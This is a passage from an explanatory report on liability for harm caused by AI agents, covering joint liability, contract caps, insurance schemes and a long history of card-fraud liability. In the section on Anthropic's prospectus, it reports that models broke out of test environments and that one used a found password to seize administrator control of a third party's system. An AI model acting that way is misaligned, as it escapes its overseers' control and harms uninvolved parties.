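Suppose the toy-maker wins, and the court holds the developer 20% responsible, the integrator 50% and the retailer 30%. The integrator then goes bankrupt and has nothing left for its creditors.

Under *several* liability, each company owes only its own share, so the toy-maker loses the integrator's $25,000. Under *joint and several* liability, the toy-maker can still collect the full $50,000 from either of the other two companies, and what each of them finally pays depends on who absorbs the integrator's share. In the table, the toy-maker collects from the developer whenever liability is joint.

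| Who receives or pays | Several liability | Joint liability, developer absorbs the missing share | Joint liability, solvent companies divide it 20:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy-maker receives | $25,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer pays in the end | $10,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Retailer pays in the end | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Integrator pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Critics object that joint liability encourages victims to pursue whichever defendant has the most money, so a developer that was 5% to blame could end up paying for everything. That is unfair, but under several liability the toy-maker loses half its money despite having done nothing wrong. Dividing the insolvent company's share between the solvent companies seems the best compromise.

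Many American states have abolished joint liability or limited it, often to defendants with at least half the fault. California keeps it for financial losses but not for pain and suffering. The EU directive makes all companies that are liable for the same damage jointly liable to the victim.

### Who pays under the contracts

Developers use their contracts to limit what they owe their customers. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the retailer's contract with the integrator has a similar cap and the retailer paid $6,000 in fees last year, it can recover at most $6,000 of the $50,000 it owes the toy-maker, even if the integrator was mostly to blame.

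An indemnity can pass the cost further down the chain. OpenAI's November 2023 business terms required customers to cover third-party claims related to "Customer Applications", the products they had built on its models. Under terms like these, if the toy-maker sued the developer, the developer could ask the integrator to pay, and the integrator might have a similar promise from the retailer.

Consumer terms also put risk on the user. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's warning that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended." It interprets the terms to make users fully responsible for what the agent does, but notes that the law on this is unsettled.

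These terms don't bind the toy-maker because it never agreed to them, whereas banks and merchants agree to a card network's rules. If the toy-maker wins against the developer, the developer has to pay even if no one honours the indemnity. An indemnity from a bankrupt retailer is worth nothing, so the developer would bear the loss it had tried to pass on.

Developers have mostly promised to protect business customers against copyright claims, which would not help a retailer whose AI agent had wiped someone else's database. Large customers can negotiate better terms than a small shop can. Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

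### Companies that cannot pay

A company with little money also has little reason to be careful. Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose an integrator has $100,000 in assets, and its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million accident. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the integrator can lose only its $100,000, so its expected liability is $1,000. A $5,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $10,000 of expected harm but reduce the integrator's expected liability by only $500.

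A developer can ignore most of a trillion-dollar disaster for the same reason, but the problem is likely to be far more common among small firms. A larger company could create it deliberately by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with almost no assets. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) adds that people who misuse AI may be unable to pay, and that the prospect of a lawsuit is particularly unlikely to deter terrorists.

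Compulsory insurance could fix this. If the integrator had to carry $2 million of cover and the insurer charged it the expected loss, the safeguard would cut its premium from $20,000 to $10,000, so the integrator would spend $5,000 on it. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the safeguard works. If it charges every integrator the same premium, compulsory insurance will pay victims without making anyone more careful.

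### Insurers' exclusions and new cover

Many policies, including general business liability and cyber insurance, already cover some harm from AI, according to EconoFact. But insurers have little reliable data on AI losses and fear that they could be very large, and some are trying to limit their exposure. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies.

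If the retailer's insurer has added such an exclusion, the retailer may discover only after the accident that it has no cover. The retailer and insurer could also dispute whether the exclusion applies, since the agent used generative AI to decide what to do but caused the damage with an ordinary delete command.

Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised since 2018. Armilla began offering AI liability policies with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. These audits could give insurers the information they need to charge safer companies less. But Li argues that limited audit trails and unpredictable behaviour make the risks of agents hard to price, so early premiums are likely to be partly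 guesswork.

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. They also warn that many businesses may depend on the same few models, so a single failure could cause losses at many of them at once. Insurers can cover thousands of shops against fire because few of them burn down at the same time, but if those shops' AI agents received the same faulty update, they could all claim at once.

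### What Anthropic told investors

In the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). It was also unsure whether its contractual caps would be "enforceable or adequate" and when an agent's action legally binds the business that deployed it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

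The public version followed on 26 October 2026. In it, Anthropic wrote that more autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It listed product liability, negligence and failure to warn among the possible claims, and said courts had not settled whether AI is a product or a service (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

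Anthropic also said its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company believes even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than the disasters it described.

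Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly because shareholders may sue over anything they leave out, so Anthropic's warnings are not predictions that it will lose in court. Its descriptions of past incidents are more useful to a claimant. Almazora reports that four models broke out of their test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and changed its settings. A claimant could cite this as evidence that similar accidents later were foreseeable.

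### The British rule for self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim. The victim must show that the car caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the driver was careless or the software was defective. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault, and can then try to recover what it paid from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

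A similar rule for agents would let the toy-maker collect $50,000 from the retailer's insurer, which could then pursue the integrator or the developer. The insurer would be better placed to do this than the toy-maker, because it could require access to the logs as a condition of the policy and spread the cost of experts over hundreds of similar claims. Interface recommends similar insurance, together with compulsory logging. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, separates the "stick" of liability from the "net" of no-fault compensation and favours exploring ways to combine such approaches. The British rule does roughly that, since the insurer pays the victim quickly and can still sue a careless manufacturer.

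The rule depends on identifying the car, usually by its number plate, but the toy-maker has only a login from a rented server. British motorists also pay, through their premiums, for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. An insurance scheme for agents would need something similar, or it would fail the victims who have the most trouble finding a defendant. Britain also has little experience with its rule, because the government does not plan to bring the rest of its self-driving law fully into force until the second half of 2027.

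### The American nuclear scheme

The United States has used a different system for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims if damages exceed the cap, but has not promised any particular amount. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators cannot defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

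The pool gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. But nobody knows how well the pool would work in a disaster, because no accident has ever exhausted the first layer. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes, backed by compulsory insurance, as nuclear operators do. Exclusive liability would save victims from working out which company in the chain was to blame. The limit is harder to defend, because a $16 billion cap would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion disaster, and developers would again have little reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

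The pool would also have far fewer members. The American scheme covers more than 90 reactors, but if five AI developers had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion, probably just as investors were pulling out of the whole industry. The scheme also wouldn't help the toy-maker, whose $50,000 loss is an ordinary accident that the British rule would handle much better.

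## How online merchants came to bear card fraud

When a thief uses a cardholder's number, she tells her bank that the purchase was not hers and normally gets her money back. Unlike the toy-maker, she does not have to find the thief, prove that anyone was careless or go to court. If the thief bought something online, the money usually comes from the shop that accepted the order. American statutes protect the cardholder but do not require the shop to pay. The shop pays because of private contracts that banks drew up for post and telephone orders, before anyone shopped on the web.

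### The parties to a card payment

A typical card payment involves a cardholder, a merchant, two banks and a network. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank that handles card payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or MasterCard connects the two banks and writes the rules they must follow.

Suppose someone orders a $200 camera from an online shop. The shop sends the card details to its acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that nobody has reported the card stolen and that the customer has enough credit, then approves the sale. The shop ships the camera. The issuer pays the acquirer, the acquirer pays the shop, and the issuer bills the cardholder.

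The banks and the network deduct fees from the payment. ClickZ's *Online Fraud* cites a 2000 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which online merchants paid an average of 2.5% plus about 30 cents per sale, while traditional shops paid 1.5% plus 30 cents. At the online rate, the shop would receive $194.70 from a $200 sale.

A shop may still lose the money after the issuer approves a payment. *Electronic Commerce* (Bohm, Brown and Gladman, 2000) explains that approval shows that the card is valid, but not that the person using it is its owner.

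The shop normally has no contract with the issuer. The network's rules bind both banks, and the acquirer's contract requires the shop to follow those rules too. A network can therefore change who pays for fraud at millions of shops by amending its rules.

### What American cardholders can lose

In the 1960s American banks posted credit cards to people who had never asked for them, and thieves stole some from the mail. In 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cardholder owes nothing for unauthorised purchases made after the loss is reported. In a dispute, the issuer has to prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

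The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 added a procedure for billing disputes. A cardholder has 60 days after the issuer sends the bill to object in writing. The issuer must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The procedure also covers charges for goods that never arrived.

Debit cards take money straight from a bank account, and Congress protected them less generously in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If a thief takes the card, the most its owner can lose depends on how quickly she tells the bank:

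| When the customer reports the problem | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the fraud | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later withdrawals that a prompt report would have prevented |

Online thieves usually have the card number but not the card, and cardholders are better protected in that case. A credit cardholder owes nothing if a thief uses only the number to order by telephone or internet. A debit cardholder owes nothing if she reports the fraud within the 60-day limit.

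In 2000 Visa and MasterCard went beyond the statutes and promised American cardholders "zero liability" for most unauthorised purchases. The promise helped reassure people who were nervous about typing their card number into a website. It cost the issuers little for online purchases, because they could already recover most of those losses from merchants.

### The rule for orders by post and telephone

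In a physical shop, the issuer normally bore the loss from a stolen card if the shop had compared the signatures and followed the other rules. For postal and telephone orders, the merchant normally bore the loss because it never saw the card. The industry calls these card-not-present payments.

Bohm, a solicitor, and two computer security specialists explain why banks would not cover sales in which the merchant never saw the card. The customer proved only that he knew the details printed on the card, which every waiter and shop assistant who had handled it could also know. A dishonest merchant could also invent an order using a card number it had on file. If the cardholder denied placing an order, the bank had no good evidence that she had placed it, so the card networks let the bank take the money back from the merchant.

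Catalogue companies could tolerate this rule because they could often check a customer's address with the bank, refuse to send goods anywhere else, and turn down suspicious orders. When shops opened on the web, the banks treated their sales as card-not-present payments too, although many of these shops sold software or database access. Bohm and colleagues point out that a seller of downloads has no delivery address to check.

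Online merchants were in effect strictly liable for card fraud, because they had to pay even when they had been careful. James McCarthy, an executive at Visa USA, described a shop that had scored the order for fraud, checked the address and asked for the card's security code. If the cardholder denied the purchase, "the merchant has the risk because it's a card-not-present transaction", he told American Banker, in *Relief for the Chargeback Blues*.

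### How a chargeback works

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment. If a thief had ordered the $200 camera, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The cardholder sees the purchase on her bill and tells the issuer that she did not make it. The issuer credits her account.
2. The issuer sends a chargeback through the network, with a code for the reason, and takes the $200 back from the acquirer.
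3. The acquirer takes the $200 from the shop and adds a fee, say $20.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence against it, such as a receipt that the cardholder signed on delivery.
5. If the banks still disagree, one of them can ask the network to decide. The losing side also pays the network's charges.

The shop has returned the $200 and lost the camera, which cost it $150, to the thief. With the $20 fee, it is down $170. Each honest sale of the same camera earns it $50, ignoring the ordinary card fees, so it needs four more sales to recover.

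With these numbers, the shop can still profit on average from accepting some doubtful orders. If an order has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, accepting it earns an average of $45 from honest customers and loses an average of $17 to thieves. Accepting orders remains profitable until the chance of fraud reaches about 23%, where 0.77 × $50 roughly equals 0.23 × $170. But the networks also penalise merchants with too many chargebacks, so a shop could not keep taking mostly orders with a 10% risk for long.

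A seller of downloads loses less from each fraud than a seller of physical goods, because another copy costs it almost nothing. But it may face many more frauds, and it has no delivery receipt to use as evidence in a dispute.

If a merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer has to cover the chargeback. Acquirers protect themselves by holding back some of a risky merchant's money. PayPal (2002), then a young online payments company, disclosed in its share prospectus that its former processor was keeping about $12 million of its funds against future chargebacks, on top of a $3 million deposit. PayPal thought this excessive. Because the acquirer is liable, a cardholder can get a refund even if the merchant no longer exists, whereas the toy-maker would get nothing from a bankrupt retailer.

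### What merchants lost

Estimates of early online fraud vary. Gartner's 2000 survey of more than 160 companies found 12 times as much fraud online as in traditional shops. According to InternetNews' *Survey*, web merchants had to bear the cost of this fraud and pay higher card fees, while card companies generally covered fraud in physical shops. Out-Law reported that Gartner later put American online fraud in 2001 at more than $700 million, or 1.14% of sales, which was 19 times the offline rate.

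CyberSource, a payments company that also sold fraud screening, surveyed merchants every autumn. According to Digital Transactions' *Special Report*, merchants said they lost 3.6% of online revenue to fraud in 2000, 2.9% in 2002 and 1.7% in 2003. The rate rose only slightly in 2004, to 1.8%, but sales had grown so much that the estimated loss rose by 37% to $2.6 billion. In that year's survey of 348 merchants, the smaller companies lost 2.5% of their revenue and the largest 1.1%, Digital Transactions reported. A big retailer can spread the cost of a fraud team over millions of orders.

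Merchants estimated their own losses in these surveys, and those with a fraud problem may have been more willing to answer. In 2000 another firm, ActivMedia, surveyed 736 companies and found that only 3% of web businesses had a "regular and substantial" problem with fraud. This conflicts with the other figures less than it seems to, because a few badly hit sellers can account for much of the total.

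The fall from 3.6% to 1.7% is what one would expect if merchants that had to pay for fraud learned to prevent it. But prevention also cost them money, and CyberSource found in 2003 that the costs of checking suspicious orders by hand and mistakenly turning away honest customers were rising. A merchant that rejects an honest order for the camera loses $50, which records of fraud losses don't include.

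### PayPal's losses and defences

PayPal let people send money by email and often funded the payments from their credit cards. Its contracts made it responsible for every chargeback unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, which an online company almost never has. PayPal launched in October 1999 and had a million users by mid-April 2000.

One of PayPal's founders recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004) that he had never heard of chargebacks when the company started. None arrived for about six months, so he and his colleagues concluded that people were fundamentally good. By June 2000, he said, PayPal was losing about $12 million a month to fraud. That figure cannot be right, because the prospectus shows $11.0 million set aside for fraud and similar losses in all of 2000, and only $2.6 million of that was for the quarter that included June. He may have been remembering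 PayPal's total operating losses, which were about $11 million a month that quarter, excluding non-cash charges.

PayPal's actual losses were serious for a small company, at 1.08% of the money it moved in the first nine months of 2000. A single wave of fraud between July and October produced $5.7 million of chargebacks. MasterCard fined PayPal for having too many chargebacks.

PayPal responded by checking billing addresses, scoring customers' behaviour, and limiting how much a new user could send before confirming a bank account. A program called IGOR monitored transfers between accounts for suspicious patterns. PayPal also charged higher fees to merchants in industries with many chargebacks.

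In the first nine months of 2001 its loss rate was 0.42%, less than half the rate a year earlier. The rate fell partly because customers were paying by bank transfer instead of credit card. But chargebacks for unauthorised use also fell as a share of card payments, from about 1.04% in 2000 to about 0.27% in the first nine months of 2001. The 2001 figure is a little too low because some chargebacks for those months had yet to arrive.

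PayPal had a strong reason to stop fraud because it was paying for the losses. It could also follow stolen money from one account to the next, whereas an ordinary shop sees only its own orders. But making a company pay for fraud does not ensure that it will find a solution in time. PayPal believed that several of its competitors had closed or cut back largely because of fraud.

### Why SET failed

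In 1996, before PayPal existed, Visa and MasterCard proposed a technical standard to combat online fraud, called Secure Electronic Transaction (SET). Each cardholder would install software and receive a digital certificate that banks recognised. The software would use the certificate to sign every order, and the merchant could verify the signature before shipping.

By July 2000 SET was "dead in the water", according to an expert quoted in Computerworld's *Gartner Survey Sparks Debate on Net Retail Fraud*. He said that merchants, who paid for the fraud, did not want to invest in the infrastructure. Bohm and colleagues suggested that SET was too elaborate and expensive to introduce.

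The division of losses made those costs harder to overcome. Merchants had the most to gain, but a shop that installed SET would get nothing from it until its customers had certificates. Issuers would have had to supply those certificates to prevent losses that fell mostly on merchants. Cardholders already got their money back after a fraud, and SET might have left them worse off. Bohm and colleagues thought banks would probably stop customers from disputing a signed order, even though a thief could copy a certificate from a home computer without the owner noticing.

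Most shops settled for encrypting the connection between the customer's browser and the website. This stopped thieves from reading card numbers in transit, but not from using numbers stolen elsewhere. When Visa and MasterCard tried again with passwords, they offered to move liability from merchants to issuers on password-protected sales, and MasterCard planned to start doing so in the United States in November 2002, according to InternetNews' *Fraud Continues to Haunt Online Retail*.

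### Disputed withdrawals in Britain

British merchants also bore the loss when a cardholder denied making a remote purchase. Britain differed from America mainly over cash machines and online banking, where no merchant is involved, so either the bank or its customer has to bear the loss.

British customers had good protection on paper. Under a statute of 1882, a bank that pays a forged cheque must normally refund its customer, however skilful the forgery. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 led to a £50 cap on losses from stolen credit cards, and banks generally applied the same cap to losses at cash machines. But the banks' terms excluded customers who had been "grossly negligent", for example by writing down their PIN without disguising it.

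That exception mattered because the banks insisted that nobody could withdraw money without the real card and the right PIN. If a customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank could refuse a refund by saying that she was lying or had been careless with her PIN. Banks often blamed the customer's spouse, according to The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash*. About 2,000 people eventually sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds, according to *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015).

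Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who advised those claimants, describes a worse case in *Liability and Computer Security*. A police constable named Munden came home from holiday, found six withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not remember making, and complained. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted fraud. The trial revealed that the bank had no security management and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions, but the court still convicted him. Bohm and colleagues report that he won his appeal after the bank refused to give his lawyers evidence about its computers.

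American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer had authorised it. Congress put this burden of proof on banks in 1978. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) instead traces the rule to a New York case, decided about two years later, in which Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals and the judge believed her over Citibank's experts.

In Britain, online banking reopened the question of who pays for fraud. By 2000 the Co-operative Bank and Lloyds TSB generally limited a customer's loss to £50. Egg, an online bank, made its customers responsible for any instruction it received before they reported a problem, even if somebody else had sent it. Bohm and colleagues argue that customers could hardly protect themselves by keeping their passwords secret. A bank that asked for the third, sixth and seventh characters of a password practically forced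 people to write it down, which some banks' terms forbade.

### Whether British banks grew careless

Anderson writes in *Why Information Security is Hard* that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands could leave losses with their customers, so they "became careless" and later suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had to cover the losses and suffered much less fraud.

Anderson's evidence for carelessness is strongest on how British banks handled complaints. A bank that assumes every complaint is false will not notice its own staff stealing or keep the central records that would reveal a pattern, and staff who know this have less to fear. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. As the lawsuit went on, the official estimate rose to one in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson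 guessed one in 10,000.

Anderson expected American banks to spend more on security than British banks because American banks bore the losses, but found that British banks spent more. They used tamper-resistant hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks relied on ordinary software. He concluded that the hardware's real purpose was to help British banks fight customers' claims, because they could cite it in court. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove if both too little and too much security count as evidence for it.

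The claim about fraud rates is weaker still. Anderson's 1993 survey drew on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, victims' statements and published reports. These are good sources for learning how thieves committed fraud, but not for comparing how much fraud Britain and America had. Anderson was also working for people who were suing the banks, and the worst-run banks were probably overrepresented in the cases he saw. Even if Britain had more fraud, differences in crime or in the cash machines might explain some of it.

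British bankers objected that the American rule would bring a flood of false claims from customers. Anderson cites an estimate that such claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. Where the risk was higher, such as in New York and Los Angeles, banks put cameras in their cash machines to see who had taken the money.

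## How card fraud losses moved between merchants and banks

Online merchants stopped paying for every fraud in about 2001, when Visa and MasterCard began letting them pass some losses to issuers. In 2015 the networks moved losses on counterfeit cards used in American shops from issuers to merchants. Under both changes, the bank or merchant paid for the fraud if it had not adopted a stronger security measure that the other was ready to use.

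### Passwords for online purchases

The online system is called 3-D Secure, though shoppers knew it as Verified by Visa or MasterCard SecureCode. As Murdoch and Anderson, in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010), describe it, a purchase worked roughly like this:

1. The shop sends the card number to Visa or MasterCard and gets back the address of a password page.
2. The shop displays that page inside its own checkout, and the customer types the password she has registered with her issuer.
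3. If the password is right, the shop receives a code and submits it to its bank with the payment.

If the cardholder later denies buying the $200 camera, the issuer normally has to bear the loss. Visa generally protected a shop that had tried to use 3-D Secure, even if the issuer had not joined the system. Without 3-D Secure, an online merchant could usually defeat a fraud chargeback only if it had checked the billing address, delivered the goods there and kept proof of delivery, according to Douglass's *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (2009).

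But a password page can drive honest customers away. Suppose 1,000 people order the camera and ten of them are thieves. With the same figures as before, each fraud costs the shop $170 and each honest sale earns it $50, so the thieves cost it $1,700. Even if 3-D Secure saves the shop all of that, the shop is worse off if more than 34 of the 990 honest customers give up at the password page.

Good measurements of these lost sales are scarce. In *Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode are broken*, the design consultancy cxpartners reported that it had watched hundreds of people use shopping sites and that its clients were losing sales because of the system. It gave no figure, and it sells advice on fixing such pages.

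By 2010 Verified by Visa alone had 250 million users, but American adoption was slow. Douglass, a payments lawyer, blames the issuers' incentives. An issuer that pressed its customers to register would annoy some of them and take over losses that merchants had been paying.

British issuers had more to gain because they could try to pass the loss on to cardholders. The Royal Bank of Scotland told customers in its terms, "You understand that you are financially responsible for all uses of RBS Secure." Anderson (2012) found that banks in many countries were charging disputed purchases to cardholders on the ground that someone had used their passwords. American law did not let issuers do this, even when the customer had been careless, which probably helps explain why American issuers were less keen on the system.

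### A weak design that spread

Murdoch and Anderson's main complaint is that the liability rules spread a badly designed system. Banks had spent years telling customers to check a site's address before typing a password, but the 3-D Secure page had no address bar. When one of the two researchers first saw the page, he traced it to its source and rang his bank, which wrongly told him that it was fraudulent.

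Registration was weak too. A typical bank let customers choose a password during a purchase to save the cost of posting one, sometimes after asking only for their date of birth. Some banks let anyone who knew a customer's date of birth reset the password. One bank asked customers to type in the PIN they used at cash machines, and criminals soon built fake pages that asked for it too.

Merchants had good reason to join anyway, because their protection from chargebacks did not depend on how well the issuer had designed its checks. Earlier systems for logging in to many sites with one password were better engineered, but they did not settle who would pay when something went wrong, and few companies adopted them. Murdoch and Anderson wanted banks to show customers the amount and the payee, then ask for a one-time code that the bank could send by text message. They also wanted regulators to let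 banks shift losses to customers only once customers had a secure way of approving each payment.

Visa advertised that its system "addressed" 73% of merchants' chargebacks. That figure matters to a merchant worried about its own losses, but it does not show that the system prevented 73% of the fraud. In 2016 the card networks' joint standards body published a redesigned version that sends the issuer more information about the order and the customer's device, so that the issuer can approve low-risk purchases without asking the customer for anything.

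### The American chip-card rule

A thief who copies a card's magnetic stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip is much harder to copy, and it produces a new code for each purchase. Until 2015, the American banks that issued cards normally bore the loss when a counterfeit was used in a shop, as they did for stolen cards. A shop that bought chip readers would therefore have spent its own money to reduce the banks' losses.

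On 1 October 2015 retailers that had not upgraded their card readers became liable, as Fortune (2015) reported that day. The result depended on what each side had done:

| Card | Shop's reader | Who normally pays if a thief uses a counterfeit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer |

Suppose new readers cost a shop $1,500 and last five years, and thieves use $500 of counterfeit cards there each year. The readers would have saved the shop nothing under the old rule, but they save it up to $2,500 under the new one. A bakery that sees $20 of counterfeit cards a year would keep its old reader and pay for the occasional fraud, which also costs everyone less in total.

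No law required the liability rule or the move to chip cards. Cooper and Zywicki stress in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* that private action brought the cards to the United States. By Visa's count, the number of American merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from fewer than 400,000 in September 2015 to about 3.7 million by 2019, or roughly 80% of storefronts. The liability rule can't explain all of that growth, since the networks had announced the change years ahead and banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, but small shops had little other reason to hurry.

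### Counterfeit fraud after the chip

Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and about 2006. Murdoch and Anderson report that losses from lost and stolen cards fell, and that counterfeiting fell until criminals began using copied British cards abroad. Losses on card-not-present payments rose by 118% between 2003 and 2008, to £328 million, more than half of all British card fraud. Murdoch and Anderson attribute the rise to the chip, but online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

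The American results are less impressive than the card networks' figures suggest. By 2019 Visa was reporting that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than 80% at shops that had installed chip readers. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed looked at debit cards across all shops in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026). She found that between 2015 and 2021 counterfeit fraud fell as a share of in-person spending on networks such as Star and NYCE, which traditionally required a PIN, but not on networks such as Visa and Mastercard.

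Both findings can be true, because thieves could take copied cards to shops that still read the stripe, and Visa's figure excludes those shops. Petrol stations were an obvious target because the networks gave them until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps. Over the next two years, counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from $8.90 to $8.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending. The timing is consistent with this explanation, although the same rate rose from $1.70 to $2.20 on the PIN networks.

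A chip also does not by itself stop a thief from using a stolen card, and American banks mostly did not ask for a PIN with it. Fraud with lost and stolen debit cards rose on both types of network from 2015 to 2023. In 2023, all in-person fraud on the Visa and Mastercard type was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 on Australian cards and $0.70 in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

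Hayashi found that the fraud rate on remote debit purchases has also climbed. Because she measures fraud as a share of the value of remote purchases, the growth of online shopping cannot by itself explain the increase. But the rate was already rising in 2011, four years before the chip rule, so the shift from counterfeiting to online fraud probably explains only part of it.

### Who pays for American debit card fraud

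Every two years the Federal Reserve surveys banks with more than $10 billion in assets about their debit cards. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) shows how fraud losses were divided among the parties, starting in 2011 and ending in 2023. Between those years, total losses rose from $7.80 to $17.63 per $10,000 spent. The approximate dollar figures in the table are these totals multiplied by each party's share.

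| Who bears the loss | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2011 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | About $0.14 | $3.84 |

Issuers' share halved, but they were losing slightly more per $10,000 than before. The extra fraud fell on merchants and cardholders.

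The Federal Reserve attributes much of the rise in merchants' share of fraud losses to the growth of remote purchases, from 9.6% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. Merchants still bear most of the fraud losses on those purchases, 65.1% in 2023, though that is slightly less than in 2011. Most of the rise in their overall share came from the old rule for mail orders applying to far more sales. The Merchants Payments Coalition, in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, is therefore only partly right to treat the rise in merchants' share as proof that the networks have shifted costs to them.

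The coalition's stronger complaint is that merchants also pay for fraud in advance, through the fee issuers collect on each debit purchase. Federal rules cap that fee for large banks at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, and the Federal Reserve added the percentage to help cover issuers' fraud losses. The percentage comes to $5 per $10,000 in purchases, almost exactly the rate at which issuers lost money to fraud in 2023.

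The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, given the legal caps on what they can owe. Prepaid cards account for some of it, since their holders bore 56.3% of the fraud losses on those cards. But cardholders' share rose for every type of fraud. Some cardholders may never notice or report a fraudulent charge, and banks may reject some claims. Hayashi suggests finding out which consumers are losing the money.

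### Bargaining power and the cheapest precaution

The law professor Adam Levitin doubts that card networks divide losses sensibly. In *Private Disordering* (2011), he argues that the strongest party writes the rules and often puts the loss on whoever is least able to stop using the system, even if that party can do little about fraud. Coase's argument that private bargaining leads to an efficient result does not apply, because millions of merchants and cardholders cannot negotiate with the networks. Levitin also points out that nearly identical card systems have different rules in different countries, and those rules cannot all be the best ones.

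The chip rule meets this standard better than the older rule for remote orders. A shop without a chip reader could stop paying for counterfeit-card fraud by buying one. But an online shop that had made every available check could still lose the money, until 3-D Secure let it shift the loss to the card-issuing bank.

Levitin proposed both a regulator to coordinate card security, with merchants and consumers properly represented, and stricter antitrust enforcement against network rules that stop merchants from charging more for costly payment methods. At a 2015 conference he was more cautious about public rules, saying that politics distorts them as market power distorts private ones. He also warned that networks may care more about growth than security, and that a data breach at one shop causes losses at other shops and at banks that never dealt with it.

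Defenders of the networks reply that nobody has to use a card. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* (Epstein and Brown, 2008) argues that contracts among banks, merchants and customers are likely to work better than government intervention, which is subject to political pressure. But it makes an exception for fraud and identity theft, so it offers the networks limited support here. The chip rule is a better argument for them, because it got millions of chip readers installed without a statute. However, Britain had finished its changeover about nine years before the American rule began.

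### Strong customer authentication in Europe

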